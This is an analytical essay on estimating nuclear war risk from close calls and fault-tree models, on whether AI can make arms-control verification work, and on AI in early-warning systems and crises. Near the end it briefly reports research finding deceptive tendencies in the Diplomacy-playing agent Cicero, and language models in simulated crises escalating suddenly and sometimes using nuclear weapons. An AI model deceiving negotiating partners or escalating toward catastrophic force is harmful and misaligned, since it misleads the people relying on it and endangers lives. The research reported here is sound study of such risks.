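Baum and colleagues list 15 close calls that began with a false alarm and three that began with an accident involving nuclear bombs or missiles. Spread over the 81 years since 1945, these 18 events average about one every 4.5 years. The list ends in January 2018, so the true frequency is slightly higher. The yearly risk from such events is their frequency multiplied by the average chance that one of them leads to war.

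| Average chance that a close call becomes war | Yearly risk | Over 100 years | Over 500 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 2% | 11% |
| 1% | 0.22% | 20% | 67% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 89% | Almost 100% |

Nobody has measured the average chance that a near miss becomes a war, but the fact that none of the 18 near misses did gives some evidence about it. If each had a 10% chance of becoming a war, the chance that none would is 0.9^18, or 15%. If each had a 1% chance, it is 83%, and at 0.1% it is 98%. The absence of war is therefore more than five times as likely at 1% as at 10%, but hardly more likely at 0.1% than at 1%. By the usual 95% standard, it excludes only chances above about 15%.

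A 15% chance of nuclear war every 4.5 years comes to 3.4% a year, almost the same as the 3.6% limit that follows from 81 years without a nuclear war. The two figures agree because both are based on those same 81 years. If historians found another 18 close calls, the frequency would double, but the highest plausible chance of war from each would fall from 15% to 8%, so the limit on the yearly risk would barely move. A longer list of close calls is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a higher risk. Learning more about the risk from these incidents requires independent evidence of how close they came to war.

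The average can also mislead if the danger was concentrated in a few incidents. The incident on the submarine B-59 is not among the 18, because Baum and colleagues class it as escalation in a crisis. If it had a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, it alone would add 0.12% a year over the 81 years, more than half as much as the 18 combined at 1% each. Researchers may learn more about the risk by establishing what happened on B-59 than by finding a dozen new false alarms.

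The list is also uneven. Baum and colleagues expect that they found a larger share of American incidents than of others, because the United States is relatively open and historians have studied it more. Lewis and colleagues point out that little is publicly known about incidents in China or North Korea, and that this is no reason to think there were none. The list also includes a 2018 alert from a state emergency agency that warned people in Hawaii of a missile but had little chance of starting a war.

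### How a false alarm could become a war

Barrett and colleagues break this chance into steps using a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Like Hellman, they multiply probabilities along a chain of events, but they do this for several chains and add the results. Their model covers only inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one side launches because it wrongly believes the other already has.

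In the American system, a warning from one kind of sensor leads to a Missile Display Conference, where officers investigate. If another kind of sensor seems to confirm the attack, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are still confident, they call a Missile Attack Conference to brief the president, who can order a launch.

From 1977 to 1983, NORAD held 999 of the first kind of conference and six of the second. No false alarm is known to have led to the third. The first filter stopped more than 99% of the alarms, which is good evidence that it works, but six cases are too few to show much about the second filter.

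There were six of these second-stage alarms in seven years, or 0.86 a year. If one in 50 reached the president, and a president launched in one out of three of those cases, the yearly risk would be 0.86 × 1/50 × 1/3, or 0.57%. If Russia's system behaved the same way, the combined yearly risk would be about 1.1%. The result depends heavily on the one-in-50 and one-in-three assumptions, for which there is almost no evidence.

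Barrett and colleagues deal with this by using ranges instead of single values. Where something has never happened, they use Bayesian statistics, as Lundgren did, but start by treating every probability as equally likely. If a leader has faced one serious false alarm and held fire, this method gives an average chance of one in three that the leader will launch at the next one. That seems too high for most leaders in peacetime. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their method has its most obvious shortcomings here.

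They also allow for war during a crisis, when officers might treat a single unresolved warning as serious. They assume that such crises happen about as often as Hellman estimated and last between 13 and 30 days. Terrorists exploding a nuclear weapon could also lead to war, but this adds much less to the risk than ordinary false alarms do.

A computer then drew 10,000 sets of values from these ranges. The median yearly risk was 0.9%, and 90% of the results were between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%.

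Those 90% limits differ by a factor of 350. At the lower limit of 0.02% a year, the chance of an inadvertent war over 500 years is just under 10%, while at the median of 0.9% it is 99%. The upper limit looks too high. Barrett and colleagues assume that the warning systems have worked in much the same way since 1975, and at 7% a year the chance of reaching 2026 without such a war would be only about 2.5%. Even the median is well above the surveyed experts' estimate of 0.25% a year for a nuclear catastrophe from any cause.

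The model is more useful for showing when the danger is greatest. Under its assumptions, the two countries spend less than 0.2% of their time in crises, but crises account for about half of the average risk, so a day of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day. This ratio depends on the same guesses as the model's other results, but it suggests that we can learn little about the danger during a crisis from decades of harmless false alarms in quiet times.

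It also suggests that governments could reduce this part of the risk without anyone above them to enforce it. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check a warning, and the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. Each would have to convince the other that its submarines had moved, without making them easier to find. If both took their forces off alert half the time, in secret so that neither could exploit it, the median would fall to 0.5%.

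The model relies so heavily on missing evidence that halving the number of false alarms does not halve the estimated risk. With fewer past alarms, there are also fewer known cases of officers stopping one, so the model assigns each alarm a higher chance of reaching a leader.

### Fourteen ways for a nuclear war to begin

Baum and colleagues extended this approach from false alarms to all 14 routes to nuclear war they could identify. In six, a state knowingly strikes first after the deliberate or unintended escalation of a war it is fighting, a war it is supporting, or a crisis. In the other eight, a state strikes because it wrongly thinks another state has already struck. Four of these begin with a nuclear explosion, such as an accident or a terrorist attack, and four with a false alarm.

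The total yearly rate is the sum of two terms. The first is the rate of threats that might provoke a first strike, multiplied by the chance that one does. The second is the rate of false beliefs that an attack is under way, multiplied by the chance that one leads to a launch. Baum and colleagues do not put numbers into this formula because they think their guesses would probably be badly wrong.

Eleven of the 14 routes involve some kind of mistake, which they take as a reason to question how reliable deterrence is. But that count depends on how finely one divides the routes. Of the 60 historical incidents on their full list, 29 belong to the three routes that involve deliberate escalation, including the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The list is too uneven to show which routes are most dangerous, but deliberate escalation deserves as much attention as computer faults.

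### What evidence would narrow the range

The easiest improvement would be for governments to release data they already have. NORAD has not published its false-alarm figures since the mid-1980s. None of the six second-stage alarms from 1977 to 1983 reached the president, but six alarms are only enough to rule out a chance above 39% that any given one would. If these alarms have continued at the same rate, there have now been about 40, and if none of those reached a president either, the limit would fall to about 7%. Russian figures would be even more valuable, because Barrett and colleagues had to assume that Russia's system works like the American one.

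The political scientist Andrew Bennett expects lists of close calls to remain biased and incomplete while so many records are classified, but thinks better lists could help set a lower limit on the risk. To set that limit, historians would also have to judge whether anyone with the power to launch believed the warning, how many more people or devices would have had to fail, and whether those failures were likely to happen together. Comparing these incidents with cases in which leaders seriously considered using nuclear weapons, as Bennett suggests, would help show what distinguishes the two.

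The most informative records would come from crises. Soviet military orders from November 1983 could show whether commanders expected an attack or were taking routine precautions. Pakistani and Indian records from May 2025 could show whether either side moved its warheads, and what each believed the other was doing. Few people who took part in the decisions of 1962 are still alive, but historians could still interview many of those who served in 1983 and 1995.

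## Whether AI can make arms agreements verifiable

An arms agreement requires current information about what each side has, while old records could show only how close past crises came to war. Without a guarantor, the parties must also catch cheating early enough to respond. In Drexler's example, the chance of catching it in time had to be at least 5% to deter a state that mainly wanted security, and at least 70% to deter one eager for victory. Narrow AI might raise the chance of detection by searching far more images and recordings than people can.

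### What inspectors have to establish

An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) advises negotiators to ask early whether the banned items are big and immovable or small and easy to hide. Missile silos are big and immovable. Digging one for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, according to the Federation of American Scientists report *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025). Within two months in 2021, several teams of private analysts announced that they had found hundreds of new silos in northern China.

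Stored warheads are much harder to check. A warhead can fit in a van, and satellites cannot see through a bunker's roof. About 8,200 of the world's 12,187 warheads are in storage or awaiting dismantlement.

| What inspectors must establish | Main methods | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many missiles and bombers are deployed | Satellites, visits to bases | Some launchers move around |
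| How many warheads those missiles carry | Visits to bases | The nose cone hides them |
| How many warheads are in storage | The owner's own declarations | Warheads are small, and their design is secret |
| Whether a state is making bomb material | Cameras and visits at declared plants, satellites | Secret plants |
| Whether a state has tested a weapon | Seismometers, air samples, satellites | Small explosions resemble other events |

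The SALT agreements of the 1970s limited launchers instead of warheads because only on-site inspectors could have counted the warheads, and Moscow refused to admit them, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*.

### How New START did it

Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifying tag. Each country could make up to 18 visits a year to check the other's data, ten of them to bases with deployed weapons.

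At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and the hosts exposed its front end. The hosts kept the warheads covered, so the inspectors counted the bumps in the cover and compared the number with the declaration. They could use radiation detectors only to check the hosts' claim that an object was non-nuclear. They could not enter warhead storage sites.

Checking ten missiles a year could expose large-scale cheating but would probably miss cheating on a small scale. If Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one. If it had cheated on one missile in fifty, the chance would have been only 18%. Mobile launchers were harder to check. Once inspectors named a base, Russia had an hour before it had to lock the base down, which was often long enough to move its launchers out.

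The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before pausing them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When Washington tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, claiming the attempt gave the United States "unilateral advantages", the Arms Control Association reported. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, and it expired three years later.

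In January 2025, nearly five years after the last inspection, the State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the New START limits. Satellites and other intelligence can therefore reveal a large breach without inspections, at least for launchers, but they are much less useful for warheads.

### What machine learning adds

As early as 1985, SIPRI listed AI among the monitoring tools that might still be far from their potential. In *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), SCSP, an American think tank that wants the government to use more AI, offers the opinion that software for spotting changes in satellite images is now mature and that intelligence agencies have been slow to adopt it.

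In 2017 Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri trained a neural network to find surface-to-air missile sites across about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. Analysts who used it matched the roughly 90% accuracy of an unaided search and cut the time from 60 hours to 42 minutes. But these sites have a distinctive layout, and a government hiding warheads would avoid building anything so recognisable.

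Radar satellites can detect subtler changes. They record the exact timing of the radar waves that bounce back from the ground, and a computer compares two passes over the same place. The signals match where the ground is undisturbed, so a truck that crossed it between passes leaves a visible strip where they differ. Morić and Korda reproduce an image of military vehicle tracks detected this way near the Russian town of Yelnya before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An algorithm could make such comparisons for thousands of sites and alert an analyst to unusual activity.

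The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has more than a thousand cameras in nuclear plants. Most of their pictures show no activity. Software trained to recognise a fuel container can pick out the frames in which one moves, and reviewers can then work out why. This saves time, but only where the host state allows cameras and shares the footage. Iran stopped sharing footage in 2021 and removed 27 cameras in 2022.

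The best-measured results concern nuclear tests. An underground explosion pushes rock in every direction, while an earthquake happens when rock slips along a fault. Explosions therefore tend to produce weaker shear waves (which shake the ground from side to side) relative to their pressure waves. Linville, Pankow and Draelos (2019) trained neural networks to tell the two apart using five years of recordings from Utah, and the networks agreed with human analysts on more than 98% of events. Most of the disagreements were errors in the analysts' labels. Arora, Russell and Sudderth (2013) built a statistical program that missed about 60% fewer events than the test-ban monitoring network's automatic system at the time.

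Such progress could reduce the number of visits a treaty needs. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that by early 1963, the American and Soviet positions on a ban on all nuclear tests differed mainly in the number of inspections of suspicious tremors allowed each year. Washington wanted seven, and Moscow would accept three. They settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests.

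AI's success with earthquakes may not carry over to finding hidden warheads. Seismologists have many thousands of labelled earthquakes and quarry blasts to learn from, but hardly anyone has labelled examples of secret warhead stores.

### Why good detectors still raise false alarms

Suppose a country has 10,000 sites that could hold warheads, and five of them secretly do. A detector that flags 95% of the secret sites and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones will flag about five secret sites and about 100 innocent ones, so only about one flagged site in 21 is a real violation. Because a government that accused its rival over any one of these sites would probably be wrong, someone has to inspect them in person.

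The detector would still make those visits far more productive. If inspectors made New START's 18 visits a year to sites chosen at random from the 10,000, they would have a 0.9% chance of reaching any of the five in the first year. If they chose at random from the 105 flagged sites, the chance would be 62% in the first year and 88% by the end of the second. Both figures are far above the 5% in Drexler's example, but the chance would not pass 70% until the second year, which may not be soon enough.

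A second detector would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If it were equally accurate, the sites flagged by both would include four or five secret ones and only one innocent one. But an ordinary army depot with fences and guards may look suspicious in both camera and radar images, so the real improvement would be smaller.

The 95% figure is also optimistic. A government that knows how the detector works will choose the secret sites that the detector is most likely to miss. If the detector caught only 20% of those sites, it would flag one secret site among about 100 innocent ones, and 18 visits would have an 18% chance of reaching the secret one.

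### Confirming a warhead without revealing its design

Inspectors at a weapons store need to know whether the objects they are shown are real warheads. Otherwise the hosts could dismantle mock-ups and keep the real weapons elsewhere, as described in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026). But measurements detailed enough to reveal a fake may also give away the warhead's design. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), fear of leaks had kept these methods out of practical use for more than fifty years.

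One solution is to compare warheads without examining any of them closely. Inspectors take a reference warhead from a randomly chosen deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to keep fakes on its working missiles. Every other warhead must then match the reference.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment with detectors in which passing neutrons leave bubbles. In a simplified example, a real warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 300 bubbles in one detector, so the hosts secretly preload that detector with 700 to bring the total to 1,000. They preload the other detectors to reach the same total. If the object being tested matches a known real warhead, the inspectors see 1,000 everywhere and learn nothing about the design. A fake that let through enough neutrons to make 500 bubbles in the first detector would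 bring its total to 1,200. The hosts cannot adjust the preloading to suit a fake, because the inspectors decide at random which detectors go behind the known warhead and which behind the object being tested.

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, instead restrict what the inspectors can see. Uranium-235, the isotope that makes uranium usable in bombs, strongly absorbs neutrons of certain energies. The apparatus times neutrons over a two-metre flight and counts only those that arrive in two short windows, one for energies that uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one for energies that it does not. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. That gap is six times the uncertainty in the measurement. A foil of undisclosed thickness in the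 beam hides how much of the absorption comes from the object itself.

This result is promising, but the test was easy. Kowitt and colleagues used thin metal plates, none of them plutonium, instead of warheads, and have not yet tried a fake made of the right material in the wrong shape. They also left out measurements from days when the neutron source was unstable. They point out that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another state.

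The experiment used no AI, and the counter's design suggests why AI may be hard to use here. Kowitt and colleagues built the counter from about 500 simple components, each big enough to X-ray or take apart, because nobody can fully check a modern chip with millions of transistors for hidden functions. A sealed AI inspector of the kind Drexler imagines would need many such chips. Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have nevertheless proposed a method that combines deep learning with this kind of comparison.

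The hosts can gain some confidence that the equipment hasn't been rigged by taking a sample of it apart. If the inspectors supply ten supposedly identical machines, the hosts can take apart eight at random and approve the other two for use. If the inspectors had rigged two machines, the chance that both would escape being taken apart is about 2%. But one rigged machine might be enough to leak a design, and it would have a 20% chance of escaping.

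### Checking limits from space

Since Russia opposes visits, Morić and Korda propose an interim agreement that satellites could check with the host's help. It would keep New START's limits and restart the exchange of data. The inspecting side would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the silo's door as a satellite passed. The host could also remove a missile's nose cone so the satellite could count the re-entry vehicles, the cone-shaped shells that hold the warheads. Bombers would have codes painted on them. An algorithm would count the bombers in radar images and direct a sharper camera to read the codes.

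Warhead stores would need other arrangements. The hosts could cover the access roads with compacted sand or lay chains across them, so that any truck would leave a trace visible to radar. They could also put concrete blocks in front of the gates, which they would have to move with heavy equipment before removing anything.

The best commercial satellite images show details about 30 centimetres across. They can show the inside of an open silo or submarine tube, but perhaps not clearly enough to tell whether it holds a missile. American spy satellites can see details of 10 centimetres or less, as outsiders learned when Trump posted a classified picture in 2019. Loading a large Russian missile into a silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites that passed overhead more often than that would have a good chance of seeing the loading.

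The plan has serious gaps. A satellite cannot tell a nuclear re-entry vehicle from a decoy, so it can establish only a maximum number of warheads. It could also easily miss the movement of a few weapons. Morić and Korda expect confidence to approach New START's level over time. That is plausible for launchers, but watching the doors of a storage site does not show how many warheads were inside at the start. Their plan for stored weapons begins with visits to sites that the hosts have declared empty.

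*New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (Albertson, 2026) proposes a new treaty that would concentrate on inspections and shared information instead of numerical limits. Such a treaty would produce better evidence, but it depends on on-site visits that Russia now refuses.

### Concealment, forgery and targeting

Satellite images are often better at confirming a tip than at starting a search, and AI might help most by finding tips in videos, documents and shipping records. China put inflatable domes over some new silos to protect them from desert weather and hide them from satellites. The analyst Hans Kristensen found the area with the help of a short video from Chinese state media, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Private researchers correctly identified Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz from commercial images in December 2002, as the Federation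 of American Scientists recounts, but an Iranian opposition group had already revealed the site.

Using AI to verify agreements also gives cheats a new target. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) warns that opponents can target the AI systems that analyse satellite images.

Cryptography can protect declarations from later changes. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport", a chain of coded records covering each warhead's life. The other side could ask to check parts of the chain. This would make it hard to rewrite a declared warhead's history, but it would not show that the first entry was true or that every warhead had a passport.

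*AI and ISR* explains that hiding missiles is often a cheaper way to protect them from a first strike than sheltering them in concrete, so even an honest state may not want inspectors to know where its mobile missiles are. Morić and Korda would therefore let the inspected state cover or remove a launcher's markings when the launcher leaves its base on patrol, though any such concession also makes cheating easier.

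### Whether verification is the real obstacle

China refuses to accept limits because it wants Russia and the United States to cut their much larger arsenals first, and inspection has little to do with its refusal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio says that real arms control must include China, according to Fox News' *World enters uncharted era as US-Russia nuclear treaty expires* (2026). While China and the United States hold to these positions, better detectors will not produce a three-way treaty. Russia also stopped New START's inspections because of a quarrel over Ukraine, not for technical reasons.

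AI may even make China more reluctant to accept limits. According to the Bulgarian site Actualno, The New York Times reviewed more than 100 studies by Chinese researchers, some of whom fear that American AI could help find and destroy China's missiles. Morić and Korda hope that China will become more willing to talk as it grows more confident that its forces would survive an attack, but AI that makes those forces easier to find would reduce that confidence.

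Verification would matter more if governments wanted deep cuts. Fifty hidden warheads are about 3% of New START's limit of 1,550, too few to change the balance. But if each side had agreed to keep only 100, a side that hid 50 more would have 50% more than its rival. Governments that hoped to reduce their arsenals to very low levels without a guarantor would therefore need a reliable way to find small numbers of hidden warheads, which neither satellites nor AI can yet provide.

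### A trial that would measure the benefit

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) urges experts to do the technical work before a deal is politically possible. Such work has a precedent in the late 1980s, when the Federation of American Scientists, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences worked together on ways to verify deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. In 1989 American and Soviet scientists measured the radiation from a nuclear warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser.

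A modern trial could begin between two allies. One would hide mock warheads as well as it could at some of several hundred real military sites. Two teams of equal size, one with AI and one without, would search the same satellite images and records, then visit the sites they suspected. The organisers would compare how many of the warhead sites each team found, and how many false alarms and visits it made.

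The trial would have to be fairly large. A team that found all five of five hidden sites might still have a true detection rate as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show a detection rate above 95%, it would have to find 59 out of 59. To show a false-alarm rate below 1%, it would have to check about 300 innocent sites without a false alarm.

In a second round, the hosts would learn how the AI worked and choose new hiding places. If the AI team still needed far fewer visits than its rival, governments could reasonably agree to deeper cuts with a limited number of inspections. If its advantage disappeared, governments would need many more visits or have to accept a larger risk of cheating.

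## Whether AI makes warning systems and crises safer

Even if inspectors caught every violation, an arms agreement would leave some warheads ready to fire, and leaders could still launch them after a false alarm or in a crisis that escalated. AI might help officers recognise false alarms and help diplomats settle disputes. It might also make nuclear weapons easier to find, which would give their owners a reason to fire them sooner. SIPRI (2025) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states are investing in military AI, partly to make decisions faster.

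### How software could catch a false alarm

American warning systems already use partly automated software to detect and track possible launches, and officers then judge what the data mean. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes how AI could help those officers. Machine learning could distinguish missiles from other objects by their speed, shape and altitude. The defence company Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the US Space Force in 2024. A program could also compare the heat from a suspected launch with recordings of earlier launches, or spot the odd readings a failing sensor produces. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and look for connections analysts might miss.

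Checks like these might have stopped the alarms that a faulty chip caused in 1980. Software that matched radar tracks against launch notices could also have identified the Norwegian rocket of 1995, because Norway had announced the launch.

If one in 50 of NORAD's serious false alarms reached the president, the yearly risk of a mistaken American launch might be about 0.57%. Software that stopped nine in ten of these alarms early would cut the risk to 0.057%, as long as people treated the remaining alarms as they do now.

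Officers might pass a larger share of the alarms that got through the software on to the president, because these alarms would be the ones that looked most like an attack and officers would know that the software had already checked them. If one in five of these alarms reached the president, instead of one in 50, the risk would be back at 0.57%.

Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. If software shortened the assessment from four minutes to one, a president would have three more minutes to call Moscow or wait for another radar report. But a military that valued speed could instead launch three minutes sooner.

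### Why the software's mistakes would be hard to find

No country has been attacked with nuclear missiles, so developers have to train and test warning software on missile tests, space launches and simulations. A program that classified every alarm as false would have been correct every time so far, but it would be useless in an attack. To show with 95% confidence that a program misses fewer than 1% of attacks, testers would need to run it on about 300 attacks without a miss. They can simulate that many, but the simulations would cover only the kinds of attack they have thought of.

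Data from crises are scarce too, although a day of crisis may be several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day. A program could become very good at recognising harmless events in quiet times and still fail when both sides had put their forces on alert. Agahi adds that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military context that the AI may lack.

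Combining sensors in one program also creates a new weakness, because a fault in shared software can make them give false alarms at the same time. Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each give a false alarm in 1% of tests. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm in one test in 10,000. If a tenth of each system's errors come from software they share, this will happen about 11 times as often. Officers who assumed the errors were independent would then treat agreement between the two systems as much stronger evidence of an attack than it was.

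People may also trust the software too much. Agahi cites the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, in which the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. She sees the strike as a warning against relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. It is hard to tell from one case how much the AI contributed, since people working from bad intelligence have made similar mistakes without it. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a paper for a British conference, argues that AI advice may also push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force.

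Unaided human judgement is not a safe standard either. Slovic and Lin (2020) describe how fast, intuitive thinking fails in decisions about nuclear weapons. People's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of deaths, so a million deaths may not feel much worse than a thousand. Slovic, a psychologist, now thinks that deceptive AI and self-deceiving people together may make nuclear war inevitable unless governments abolish the weapons. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* (Slovic, 2026), he treats reducing the risk now as a step towards abolition. His claim of inevitability has the same weakness as Hellman's, because it requires that the yearly risk never falls far enough to make lasting peace possible.

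AI could also contribute to nuclear escalation without being part of a warning system, by affecting the information that people receive. Herbert Lin has sketched three imaginary crises in which this happens, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). One is over Taiwan, one is between the United States and North Korea, and one begins with a NATO exercise in Europe, as the Soviet alert of 1983 did.

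### How better tracking could make states fire sooner

A state whose missiles are hard to find can wait during an alarm, because enough of them would survive a real attack for it to retaliate. It loses that advantage if a rival can use AI to find its mobile launchers in satellite images and other data.

Chinese researchers have worried for years that AI could make crises more dangerous. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a SIPRI study, summarises a 2018 report from Tsinghua University. The report argued that American tracking technology could put leaders under more pressure to strike first long before it could find every missile, because it only had to make retaliation less credible. A threatened state could attack or deceive its rival's sensors instead, but according to the report, this might also lead to accidental escalation. The report also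 described some benefits, since better reconnaissance could give suspicious rivals more reliable information about each other. A researcher at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement.

The New York Times's November 2026 review of Chinese research found similar fears in recent work. In one study, two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the American nuclear decision process from 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, describes the 90 seconds as the time left for decisions in nuclear crises generally. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* describes it more carefully as a scenario for how quickly Washington could act.

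Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told The New York Times that China fears an American strike as soon as any weapon moves or leaves its hiding place, according to *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. However, La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that the review does not show that AI can already find mobile or hidden missiles, and contains no official Chinese statement.

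An attacker would need very high accuracy to make a first strike safe. To have even odds of destroying all of 100 mobile missiles, it would need a 99.3% chance of destroying each one, if the attempts were independent. With a 90% chance for each, about ten missiles would survive. A cautious American president would fear those ten, but a cautious Chinese leader might fear that American missile defences would stop them, and might decide to launch before losing the other 90.

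The main danger is therefore probably a launch after a false alarm rather than a deliberate surprise attack. If China's move towards launch on warning added a tenth of the 0.57% yearly risk in the American example, that alone would create a 25% chance of war over 500 years.

American planners have a similar worry about their submarines. Saalman cites a 2024 report from the Livermore weapons laboratory, which warned that AI, better sensors and autonomous vehicles threaten the submarine fleet and suggested exploring mobile land-based missiles to supplement it. China has built some 320 new silos and, in July 2026, test-fired a long-range missile from a submarine, so each country is considering or developing a kind of weapon that the other fears losing.

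China also hopes to eventually track American submarines worldwide. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes an analysis by Georgetown University researchers. China has requested underwater vehicles and sensor networks for this purpose.

That goal may be far off. Sea water blocks radar and most light, so searchers depend largely on sound, and no program can recover a sound too faint to reach its sensors. If a rival destroyed half of the American submarines at sea, about 240 warheads would survive on the others. In the 2024 survey, the prospect of submarines becoming easier to find by 2030 did not change the median forecast of nuclear catastrophe. This is some evidence against alarm about submarines, but weaker evidence about China's mobile missiles, which the question did not cover.

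### What a promise of human control covers

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". All nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have made some promise of this kind, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

The agreement between Biden and Xi has led to little. The American and Chinese governments have held no formal talks on the subject since. In November 2025 China promised in a policy paper to keep human control over "relevant weapons systems", without specifying nuclear ones. Saalman considers this a return to vaguer language.

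The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen in November 2026 did not mention AI. According to Clubic, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions that use AI. This is only the American account, and it does not include Russia.

SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* points out that governments also have no agreed definition of human control. The American policy of 2022 is fairly broad, requiring a person "in the loop" for every action critical to informing the president's decision or carrying it out. The general in charge of American nuclear forces told Congress in 2025 that he would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California,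 told The New York Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch. A president who ordered a launch because of false information would still have kept the promise of human control.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* proposes that nuclear states conduct fail-safe reviews of the whole system. These are regular, independent checks that nuclear weapons and the systems around them are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment behaved largely as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately. Both assumptions are weaker for AI, which commercial firms develop quickly and which can affect many parts of a nuclear force at once. AI developers and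 nuclear officers also seldom understand each other's field.

Experts in the 2024 survey rated such reviews among the most effective policies. Their great advantage over treaties is that a government can carry them out alone.

### Threats that nobody can call off

Some governments may want less human control. The Soviet Union deployed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. If the system detected a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and could not reach the leadership, it would automatically give a lower-ranking officer the authority to launch.

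Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that an aggressor could use automation too. They asked British MPs and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any NATO country that came to Estonia's aid. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

Automating a nuclear threat helps an aggressor by making the threat more believable. NATO might expect a Russian leader to hesitate because carrying out the threat would be suicidal, but a machine would carry it out automatically. This works only if Russia can convince NATO that nobody in Moscow can switch the machine off, which would be hard to prove. Survey answers are also only a rough guide to what governments would do, because respondents risk nothing by backing down or standing firm. If two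 rivals did automate their threats, a single faulty reading could start a war that neither wanted.

### Whether AI could help rivals reach a deal

A good mediator might stop a crisis before anyone has to judge whether a warning of attack is real. The best-known test of AI as a mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in Science in 2024. People in small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the group might agree on, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The participants then criticised the most promising draft, and the system revised it.

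More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and discussion tended to bring their views closer together. This is a modest success, but the human mediators were ordinary participants, and an experienced diplomat might have done better.

Great powers would be much harder to reconcile than the British groups, in which nobody had an army or a reason to lie about its strength. Suppose A will accept no less than 50 percent of a disputed province, and B will concede up to 70. If both told an AI mediator the truth in confidence, it could propose 60. But A gains by claiming it needs 65, and B gains by claiming it can concede only 55. If both do so, there appears to be no possible deal. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, when a buyer and a seller each keep secret how much they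 value the item, no set of rules can generally secure every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. A dispute between states differs from a sale, and the enormous destruction of a nuclear war leaves far more room for agreement. Still, a mediator's intelligence does not by itself remove either side's reason to lie.

AI could also advise one side in negotiations. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero finished in the top tenth of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, notes that research on AI in this game has found both impressive negotiating skill and a worrying tendency to deceive. Honest advice on what the other side would accept could still prevent a war.

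### What language models do in simulated crises

In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

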